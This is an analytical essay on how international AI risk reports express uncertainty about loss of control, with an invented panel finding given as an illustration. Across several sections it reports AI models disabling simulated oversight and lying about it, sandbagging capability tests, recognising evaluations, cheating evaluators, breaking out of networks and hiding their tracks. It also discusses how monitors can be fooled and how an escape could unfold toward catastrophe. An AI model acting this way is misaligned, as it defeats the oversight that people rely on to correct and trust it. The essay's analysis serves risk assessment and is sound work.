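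Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible, and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible. Readers can't tell from these counts how many experts hold each view. Surveys of AI researchers, though flawed, would have given them a rough idea.

The chapter is more useful on why experts disagree. Loss of control requires three conditions, and experts differ about all of them:

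- **Capabilities.** AI systems would have to be able to evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist attempts to stop them.
- **Propensity.** They would have to tend to use these abilities against people's intentions, either because someone directed them to or because training had given them the wrong goals.
- **Deployment.** People would have to use them in settings where they could do serious damage, for example with access to power grids or cloud computing.

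Bengio and colleagues then describe the evidence for each condition. In laboratory tests, for instance, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But the models could not reliably complete key steps needed to copy themselves to new computers, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. Such evidence can show which experts have the better argument on a particular condition, even if nobody can yet put a probability on the whole event.

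The summary also makes one firm statement about loss of control: "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". It is much clearer than the sentences around it, but readers need to know how well supported it is. The same chapter reports that leading models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. In some experiments, models scored lower on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. If tests can miss capabilities, a statement that models lack them should come with a confidence level, or at least a mention of this weakness in the tests.

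Readers also need to know when the statement was written. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, so they wrote it before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in doesn't prove the statement wrong, because a break-in is not the same as an irreversible loss of control. But someone who quotes the statement about "current systems" in late 2026 is applying it to systems that Bengio and colleagues had not seen.

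Finally, readers should not treat the report's table of contents as a ranking of dangers. Bengio and colleagues warn that a risk's inclusion in the report doesn't necessarily mean that it is likely or severe, or that governments should act on it. This warning is at the start of the chapter on risks, so someone who goes straight to the pages on loss of control won't see it.

### Scenarios and forecasts for 2030

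Bengio and colleagues are willing to print probabilities on other subjects. The table shows how they answer six questions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI models solve 55 per cent of a set of undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027? | 50 per cent chance |
| Could the next few years squeeze as much AI progress into two years as took place from 2018 to 2024? | 20 per cent chance (AI forecasting experts), 8 per cent (superforecasters) |
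| How much of US electricity will AI use at the end of 2030? | 7.4 per cent in the median forecast |
| Will AI progress stall, slow down, continue or accelerate by 2030? | All four are plausible |
| Could models released in 2025 help novices make biological weapons? | Developers could not rule it out |
| Will people lose control of AI systems? | Expert opinion "varies greatly" |

The first three answers come from forecasters, whose predictions can be checked. The forecasters also gave an even chance that models would solve 75 per cent of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030. According to the United Nations panel, the best score on FrontierMath had already reached 88 per cent in 2026. The comparison isn't exact, because the panel's figure covers a wider set of problems, including research-level ones. But it suggests that the forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, which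 readers can consider when they see the group's other estimates.

Nobody can check the word "plausible" in this way. The four scenarios come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries. In the slowest, AI systems in 2030 are much like those of 2025. In the fastest, they match or surpass people at mental tasks. Each scenario has a historical parallel: passenger aircraft stopped getting faster after about 1960, the discovery of new antibiotics slowed down, computer chips improved steadily for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved faster and faster. These hand-picked examples show that all four patterns have occurred before, but they don't show how often each occurs.

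Bengio and colleagues explain that experts disagree about which scenario is most likely. This is a fair reason to leave out probabilities, and the IPCC's scenario writers gave a similar one in 2000. But readers who see four scenarios may assume that each has a 25 per cent chance, which nobody has claimed. Without starting probabilities, readers also can't work out how likely each scenario is after new evidence arrives. Five months later, for example, the UN panel found that AI progress had not slowed and might be accelerating, which counts against the first scenario.

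Scenarios still help with planning, because an official can check whether a policy would work in all four. Bengio and colleagues recommend this kind of contingency planning, which resembles robust decision making. It doesn't determine how much to spend on preparing for the fastest scenario.

Numbers can mislead readers too if a report doesn't explain where they come from. Bengio and colleagues write in their chapter's summary that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but in the main text they write that it could grow about 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. Fivefold annual growth gives the first figure after three years and the second after five, so the calculations may have different starting dates. Still, a planner who uses the second figure will expect 24 times as much growth as one who uses the first. The IPCC asks its authors for a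 "traceable account" of each finding partly to prevent this kind of confusion.

A small uncertainty in a growth rate can also become a large uncertainty in the result. Researchers measure AI agents by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks the agents can complete. Bengio and colleagues give a length of 30 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate, doubling about every seven months. The UN panel gives a doubling time of four to seven months. Starting from 30 minutes, the length would reach about 190 hours (24 working days) after five years if it doubled every seven months, and about 16,000 hours (eight working years) if it doubled every four. If a report gives only the doubling time, readers have to calculate this difference themselves.

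### METR's three estimates for one model

Even the current length can be hard to establish. In June 2026 METR, the research group behind this measure, published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimate depends on how METR scores the model's cheating in the tests, and METR considered none of the three robust.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At the doubling times above, that gap represents one and a half to almost three years of progress. By publishing all three estimates instead of an average, METR showed readers that the uncertainty came mainly from one source.

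The three figures are useful for somewhat different questions, though they may not satisfy a reader who just wants to know how long GPT-5.6 Sol can work unaided. Someone estimating how much useful work the model can do has reason to disregard results it got by cheating, while someone worried about loss of control may be more interested in the cheating itself, since it shows the model pursuing a goal in a way its testers did not intend.

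### Developers that "could not rule out" a danger

In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues describe this decision several times in slightly different words. In one place, the companies could not rule out that the models would "meaningfully help" novices. In another, they could not exclude that the models would "assist" them, and in a third, they could not "confidently" rule this out.

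These three sentences differ in meaning, and their readers could form quite different ideas of what the companies had found. An internet search can give a novice some assistance, so almost no developer could rule out assistance of any kind, but a developer might be able to rule out help that makes a real difference. A developer that is 90 per cent sure its model is harmless might be willing to rule out the danger, but not to do so confidently.

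The companies' own rules are more specific:

- **OpenAI** classes a model as "High capability" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". It treated two products, GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, as belonging to this class. It called this a "precautionary approach", since it lacked definitive evidence.
- **Anthropic** released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. Its tests had not found definitive evidence that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could not rule out that further tests would.
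- **Google DeepMind** sets "Critical Capability Levels" and an early warning that comes before them. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was its first model to set off the warning for biological and chemical risks, and the company added protections.

In all three cases, the company's finding leads to an action, even without a probability. This makes "could not rule out" more useful here than in the IPCC's sentence about sea level, which left planners to decide what to do. The IPCC also used the phrase about the disaster itself, whereas the AI companies used it about a model's possible dangerous ability. For a disaster to follow, someone would still have to want to use that ability, get past the safeguards, obtain the equipment and materials, and carry out difficult laboratory work, so the companies' statements don't mean that an attack is likely.

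A company can reasonably act on such a finding without a probability if the safeguard is cheap compared with the possible harm. Suppose stronger filters cost $10 million and would prevent an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. They are worth buying if the chance of such an attack is above 1 in 10,000. Tests on a few dozen people can't show that the chance is lower than this, so the company can buy the filters without estimating the chance.

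The same finding is not enough to justify a measure that costs $10 billion, such as keeping a very profitable model off the market. That would require a chance of at least 1 in 10, and a government can't tell from "could not rule out" whether the chance is close to that.

Developers could often add a number even when they can't rule out a danger. Suppose a company asks 30 novices to attempt a harmless laboratory task with a model's help, and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 9.5 per cent, the company would still have a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes. It can report an upper limit of about 9.5 per cent for this task. With 300 novices and no successes, the limit would fall to 1 per cent. The limit applies only to people and tasks like those in the test, but readers could use it to tell whether the company had failed to rule out a danger after a thorough search or a brief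 one.

Without such details, the phrase will become less informative over time. Bengio and colleagues explain that a model's performance varies with the instructions and examples it receives, so testers can seldom prove that it cannot do something dangerous. If each new model is more capable than the last, developers will be even less able to rule out the danger. They will then use the same words for a model that barely helps a novice and for one that could guide a novice through the whole process.

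### Checks on the developers' judgements

Outsiders have few ways to check what the companies decided. The United Nations panel notes that companies set their own risk thresholds, without a standard test or external verification. They also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on the companies' goodwill.

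The published evidence on biological weapons supports caution but not a particular level of risk. Bengio and colleagues report that one OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Most earlier studies of whether AI helps people carry out relevant tasks found little or no effect, but the studies were small and used older models. A more recent study found that AI systems without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone. Bengio and colleagues take that result from the Anthropic document that explains the decision on Claude Opus 4, so it isn't an independent check on the company's judgement.

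Other experts argue that novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures. Most tests can't settle this because they measure a single tool or a harmless substitute for the real task. Bengio and colleagues write that it is unclear whether such tests overstate or understate the risk. This wording is more informative than just calling the risk uncertain, because readers learn not to treat the test results as either a best case or a worst case.

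### The UN panel's "catastrophic outcomes"

The strongest warning in the United Nations panel's summary is that the gap between AI capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The word "may" is compatible with almost any probability. The summary doesn't define "catastrophic", and the examples after the warning range from fraud and disinformation to the misuse of biotechnology. Readers could therefore agree with the warning whether they picture widespread fraud or the end of humanity.

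Elsewhere the panel is more specific, writing that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. This is level B on the IPCC's ladder of precision, where authors know the direction of a change but not its size. A government can use such a finding, for example by limiting what AI agents may do in hospitals and power stations, even if it doesn't know how large the risk was to begin with.

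At the end of the report, the panel lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions. There are seven:

- whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies
- its effects on jobs
- the use of AI by non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons
- its demands on energy, water and other resources
- the effects of its supply chain
- how well existing rules and policies work
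- its effects on individuals and societies

This is good practice because a reader can see at once that the panel believes AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological attacks but considers the extent of the risk poorly understood. Without the list, readers might give every statement in the report the same weight.

Loss of control isn't among the seven subjects on the list, although the panel describes methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems as underdeveloped. The panel calls the seven subjects examples, so the omission doesn't mean the panel is confident in its conclusions about loss of control. But a reader who uses the list to find the report's weakest areas could easily think it does. The IPCC avoids this problem by rating each of its main findings.

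The panel treats economic uncertainty in much more detail than catastrophe. It reports forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. It also gives the median estimate from a large survey and explains that the forecasters disagree mostly about how labour markets will absorb AI, and much less about how far AI will advance. This shows economists how wide the range is and what research might narrow it. The panel gives no comparable range for catastrophic outcomes.

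The United Nations press release used stronger wording. It quotes Bengio as saying that science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. This is true, but few activities could meet that standard. Even under the most optimistic of the dam panel's three models, no engineer could guarantee that the dam will hold. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the AI panel, said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were "too high". Judging a risk too high requires some idea of its size and of how much risk is acceptable. The AI panel's report gives neither for the risk to the human species, so Ressa's statement is best read as her own judgement.

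### Reasons for leaving out probabilities

Both reports describe obstacles to estimating a probability of catastrophe, though neither argues fully against giving one. Bengio and colleagues point to a lack of detailed threat models for loss of control, and of estimates of how uncertain future capabilities are. They call the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". For biological and chemical weapons, a realistic experiment could break national security laws or international treaties, and publishing the results could help an attacker. Governments also keep some of the relevant data secret.

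Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the details of an experiment but a weaker reason to withhold a rough estimate of the risk. A panel with access to the secret results could publish a range for the risk without revealing the instructions or test questions behind it. Readers would have to trust the panel, as they already do when it says it cannot exclude a danger.

The way panels reach agreement probably also affects the wording. The United Nations report represents a "broad consensus" among 40 members, none of whom had to endorse every point. Members who disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe can all sign a sentence containing "may", but they can't all sign one that gives a single probability. The IPCC had a similar difficulty with rapid ice loss.

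A panel that can't agree on one number could still publish the spread of its members' estimates. This would fit the UN panel's mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. The usual objection is that publishing guesses makes them look authoritative. That objection is stronger for an official report, because newspapers might quote the highest estimate as the UN's forecast. But it applies less to a chart of all 40 answers, shown with the reasons for the highest and lowest, than to an average in the summary.

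## Applying the practices to an AI loss-of-control finding

A chart of a panel's estimates is useful only if readers know exactly what the panel was estimating. A finding such as "experts disagree about loss of control, which could be catastrophic" is too vague for them to know. Real reports have used similar wording. e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* quotes the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, in which some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw "a modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because of its severity. The 2026 edition described only two groups, and readers can't tell whether experts changed their minds or the writers merged two of the groups.

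The example below rewrites the vague finding so that a government could use it. The panel, its experts and all their numbers, including the thresholds in the definitions, are invented for illustration.

### Defining the event

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses an older definition of risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The vague finding contains no scenario and only implies a likelihood and consequences.

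People also use "loss of control" for very different events. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell applied it to events that had already happened, such as OpenAI's agents taking over part of the company's own computing equipment. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defined it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which there is "no clear path to regaining control". The July break-in at Hugging Face arguably met the UN panel's definition for a few days, but it did not meet the stricter one because people stopped the agents.

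The fictional panel therefore defines two events:

- **Escape.** An AI system keeps running without human direction for at least 30 days while its operator and national authorities try to stop it.
- **Catastrophe.** An escape directly causes at least 100,000 deaths.

Either event counts if it happens anywhere in the world from 2027 through 2031. The second definition counts only deaths, not financial losses.

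The words "anywhere in the world" make a large difference. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same AI system can look safe or dangerous depending on whether the risk of harm is measured for one interaction or for a whole population. Suppose each task given to an AI agent has a 1 in 10 billion chance of leading to an escape. If agents carry out 10 billion tasks in five years, the chance of at least one escape is 63 per cent.

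### From one finding to six claims

The panel next divides the subject into claims it can support separately, and states each at the most precise level it can defend on the IPCC's ladder of precision. The IPCC wrote the ladder for quantities such as rainfall, but the panel treats the probability of an event as a quantity too, so it can report it as a direction, an order of magnitude or a range.

| Rung | Subject of the claim | What the panel reports (invented) |
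|---|---|---|
| F. Full distribution | Time needed to stop an agent inside its developer's data centre | Median 12 minutes, 90% range 3 to 50 minutes, from 200 drills |
| E. Single probability | Some developer reports that an agent broke out of a test environment in 2027 | 95% |
| D. Range | Some AI system is able to escape for 30 days by the end of 2031 | 30 to 80% |
| C. Order of magnitude | Time needed to remove one of today's agents once it has copied itself to outside computers | Days, not minutes or months |
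| B. Direction | Effect on the chance of an escape if people give agents more freedom to act | Higher, by an unknown amount |
| A. Evidence and agreement only | Whether an escape would cause a catastrophe | Limited evidence, low agreement |

The panel can be most precise about the claims that matter least for a catastrophe. An official who read only the first row might think that people could stop any agent within an hour, but the drills involved only agents still running inside the building.

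The panel also has to describe how strong the knowledge behind its range for rung D is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends this for fairness evaluations. The panel's range of 30 to 80 per cent comes from tests of separate skills, such as renting servers, because nobody has seen a system survive for 30 days.

### The spread of judgements

An AI system that can escape may never do so. The panel asks 20 experts how likely an escape is by the end of 2031 if some system has the ability.

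| Answer (invented) | Number of experts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 |
| 1% | 6 |
| 5% | 3 |
| 30% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |

No expert gave an answer close to the mean of 16 per cent, and only three chose the median of 5 per cent. When the panel asks for reasons, the experts with high answers say that agents will keep finding ways around the software that monitors them, while those with low answers expect the software to catch the agents.

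The panel then repeats the question under two assumptions. It calls monitoring "reliable" if outside testers find that it catches at least 99 of 100 staged escape attempts.

| Assumption | Chance of an escape if a system has the ability (invented) | Overall chance of an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring is reliable | 0.1 to 5% | 0.03 to 4% |
| Monitoring is not reliable | 10 to 50% | 3 to 40% |

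The last column multiplies the lower figures by 30 per cent and the upper ones by 80 per cent. This assumes that monitoring doesn't affect whether the ability emerges. The ranges are still wide, but most of the disagreement is now about something testers can investigate.

Well-known estimates often come with conditions too. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes they will do better, but thinks the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policies. A takeover is also a more extreme event than a 30-day escape, so a chart that showed his 50 per cent among the panel's 20 answers would combine answers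 to different questions.

### What the finding leaves out

The panel's definition of an escape excludes three routes to losing control. One is people gradually handing over decisions to AI, which has no clear date. Another is someone deliberately releasing an agent and making no attempt to stop it. The third is an attacker directing the AI system throughout. Casper and Mindermann count the first two as loss of control, and report that some agents already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Under their definition, the panel's 40 per cent is therefore not an upper limit. The finding also leaves out deaths after 2031 and any means of escape that the panel did not think of.

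### A storyline for the ambiguous part

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no defensible probability that an AI's escape would cause a catastrophe. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* therefore describes one way this could happen and identifies which steps people have already observed. Its evidence for the early steps comes from OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests between May and July 2026.

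| Step in the storyline | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| Agents get around network restrictions and break into another company | Yes, in 2026 |
| They try to hide what they have done | Yes, in 2026, after cheating an evaluator |
| They survive on outside computers for a month while people try to remove them | Not observed |
| They begin to treat people as obstacles | Not observed |
| They disable power and hospital systems across a region, and more than 100,000 people die | Not observed |

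According to Christiano and Wiblin, the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. The later steps toward a catastrophe could be far harder than the early ones, and the storyline gives no evidence about how much harder, so the incident does not mean that the world is two-fifths of the way there. Hospitals and power companies can still use the storyline to plan for a specific failure.

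### What would change the panel's mind

The panel names the observations that would lead it to revise the finding, and which part each would affect:

- If an agent survives on outside computers for a week while people try to remove it, the panel will raise its range for the ability to escape.
- If two independent teams find that monitoring catches at least 99 of 100 staged attempts by each leading model, the panel will use the lower range for an escape.
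- If an agent disrupts a physical service, such as a power grid, without instructions to do so, the panel will reassess whether an escape could cause a catastrophe.

It also sets the finding to expire six months after publication, because not seeing these events is informative only if someone has been looking for them.

### The finished finding

The panel could print the following paragraph:

> *This is an illustration, and all numbers are invented.* An AI system "escapes" if it keeps running without human direction for at least 30 days while its operator and national authorities try to stop it. There is a 30 to 80 per cent chance that some system will be able to do this by the end of 2031. The chance that an escape happens by then is 0.03 to 4 per cent if monitoring catches at least 99 of 100 staged attempts, and 3 to 40 per cent if it does not. The 20 experts disagree mainly about whether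 monitoring will be that reliable. The panel cannot estimate the chance that an escape would kill at least 100,000 people, because evidence is limited and agreement is low, but this does not mean the chance is small. Escaped agents could, for example, disable power and hospital systems. Agents broke into another company in 2026, but nobody has observed the later steps. The finding does not cover deliberate releases, attackers who direct AI systems, or the gradual handover of decisions to AI. The panel will revise it if an agent survives removal for a week, if independent tests show monitoring is reliable, or if an agent disrupts a physical service without instructions. The finding is based on evidence up to December 2026 and expires in July 2027.

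Many officials will read only the summary, where the ambiguous part of the IPCC's sea-level findings tended to get lost. This version keeps it:

> *This is an illustration, and all numbers are invented.* The chance that an AI system escapes human control for at least 30 days by the end of 2031 is 0.03 to 4 per cent with reliable monitoring and 3 to 40 per cent without it. Nobody can yet say how likely such an escape would be to cause mass deaths, but this does not mean the chance is small.

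The short version drops the storyline, the omissions and the expiry date, but it keeps the condition beside the numbers and gives the ambiguous part a full sentence. An editor might instead write "experts put the chance of losing control of AI at 5 per cent". That figure is the median answer to a question that assumed the ability already existed, and many readers would mistake it for the chance of a catastrophe.

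The panel can check the summary by asking a few officials who have read it how likely a catastrophe is. They should answer that the panel doesn't know, except that a catastrophe can't be more likely than an escape. If they answer "5 per cent" or "close to zero", the panel should rewrite the summary.

### Proposals for AI assessments

Most proposals for AI assessments concern who should write them and what evidence they need, and few discuss how to word individual findings. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget and Dennis, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed a UN process that covers AI broadly and involves governments, alongside an independent yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report now roughly fill these roles.

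In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) wanted the leading AI research conference to take on part of the work. Drawing on the IPCC's history, he proposed a standing working group, a special paper track, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. Such surveys could supply the spread of opinion that the fictional panel got from its 20 experts. He responded to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that climate scientists did too, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to reduce the uncertainty. The fictional experts do this when they accept a common test of monitoring.

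Bommasani acknowledged that seeking consensus can play down extreme outcomes, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. He described the IPCC's likelihood terms as a way to express uncertainty when authors cannot reach consensus, but under the IPCC's 2010 guidance, low agreement is a reason to withhold a likelihood. A panel that followed his description could attach likelihood terms to claims about extreme risks, where experts agree least.

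The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls the assessment of loss of control "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It suggests that researchers can make the assessment more concrete by measuring early signs, such as whether AI systems copy themselves or resist shutdown. It treats the results as evidence about separate abilities, not as proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control. The fictional panel needs this kind of evidence for its range on rung D.

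In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use a method from defence planning to identify what a government must be able to do across many different crises, without using any likelihoods. For loss of control, they create eight scenarios by varying three features: whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. They then judge whether each government capability would help in each scenario, whether the government could use it in time without preparation, and whether anything could replace it.

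This approach is useful for the part of the finding that has no probability. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's classified risk assessment leaves out risks with a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000, so someone has to estimate a risk's likelihood before it can be included. In their pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, with no substitute for any of them. But they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities they had listed, with at most two people rating each, so they present the results only as a demonstration of the method.

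Even without likelihoods, the method is not neutral, because the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. If most of the scenarios involve fast-moving AI, the capabilities for that future will rank highest. A government also cannot use the method to decide when to act, so it would still need an assessment with warning signs like the fictional panel's.

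### How far the practices transfer to AI

Evidence about AI goes out of date much faster than evidence about ice. The International AI Safety Report said that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report" (quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), and it issued an interim update in October 2025. The UN panel plans thematic briefs between its regular assessments. It published the first, though only as an unedited advance version, on 21 September 2026, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

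Separate claims make such updates easier. If a new model is clearly able to escape, readers can replace the panel's estimate of 30 to 80 per cent with 100 per cent. They can then work out, without reconvening the panel, that the chance of an escape is 0.1 to 5 per cent with reliable monitoring and 10 to 50 per cent without it. This holds only if the experts' other answers still apply to the new model, so the finding also needs an expiry date.

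Bengio and colleagues found that some AI models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently during the test. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *AI Deception* warns that tools for detecting deception by AI are not keeping pace.

The possibility that a model hides a dangerous ability during testing weakens reassuring results but affects alarming ones much less. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of having the ability, and a test detects the ability 90 per cent of the time when it is present and never reports it by mistake. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.4 per cent. But if a model with the ability would hide it half the time, the chance falls only to 12 per cent. If the test finds the ability, the model has it in either case. A panel should therefore state how likely the test was to find the ability, and give a range if nobody knows.

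The same problem affects the panel's test of monitoring. Testers can order an agent to attempt an escape instead of waiting for it to misbehave on its own. But an agent that recognises the test could fail on purpose and make the monitoring look better than it is. Testers can partly check for this by having human hackers attempt the same escape. If they can't rule out deliberate failure, the panel should keep using the higher range.

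A third difference is that developers hold much of the data. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three escapes, according to Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?*. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how hard companies look. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told Anadolu that companies such as OpenAI have an interest in "hyping up the capabilities of their systems". They may also want to hide failures, so outsiders cannot simply adjust the companies' figures in one direction.

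The best reply is to state who supplied the evidence for each claim, and to state the claim less precisely when all the evidence comes from one company. The UN panel's brief combined disclosures by both companies with an independent investigation by METR. Casper and Mindermann want secure arrangements in which outside testers cannot copy a model and its developer cannot see which tests they run. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) suggested that national governments collect most of the data and the UN combine it, as the World Health Organization does for epidemics. If a company refuses access, none of this helps, and the panel should report the refusal and give a wider range.

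The lack of an accepted theory is the hardest objection to answer. Glaciologists disagree about collapsing cliffs but agree on much of the physics of ice. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report's warning that predicting how models acquire new capabilities is often difficult "even for developers". Performance on standard tests also does not reliably predict what a model will do in the real world.

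The lower rungs of the ladder are meant for subjects without a reliable theory, and the fictional panel uses them for the claims that most need a theory. But experts also use a theory to rule out impossible storylines. An ice sheet cannot raise the sea by more than the water it contains, but nobody knows of a similar limit on what a future AI system could do. The panel can mark which steps in a storyline people have observed, but this is a weaker check because a step that has never happened may still be possible. Given this objection, the panel cannot yet justify a single probability of catastrophe, but it should still make its finding specific.

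### Delay and alarm

People can use "deep uncertainty" to support whatever they already wanted to do. A company that opposes regulation can argue that the danger is unproven, while a campaigner can argue that nobody has shown it to be small. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports a warning by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. If no takeover happens, the warning could still have been right, because he said only that a takeover might be possible.

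The UN panel's brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. That wording prevents two mistakes but doesn't help a government choose what to do. The government still has to decide how cautious to be, and therefore which end of a range of estimates to act on.

A government can sometimes avoid this choice by checking whether a measure is worthwhile across the whole range. Suppose that cleaning up after an escape would cost $20 billion even if nobody died, and that a $200 million programme would make monitoring reliable. By the fictional panel's figures, there is at least a 30 per cent chance that some system will have the ability, and reliable monitoring would then lower the chance of an escape by at least 5 percentage points. The programme therefore lowers the overall chance by at least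 1.5 points, which is worth at least $300 million in avoided cleanup costs. The government should pay for it now, even if the risk of mass deaths remains uncertain.

A $50 billion pause in AI development would save at most $8 billion in clean-up costs, even if it removed the risk completely, so the case for it depends on the deaths it might prevent. If the government values 100,000 lives at $1 trillion and the chance of an escape is 40 per cent, the pause is worthwhile only if an escape has at least a 10.5 per cent chance of causing that many deaths. If the chance of an escape is 3 per cent, the pause is not worthwhile even if an escape is certain to cause those deaths, though a much higher death toll could still justify it. The panel cannot say which case applies, so its finding neither justifies the pause nor shows that it would be a mistake.
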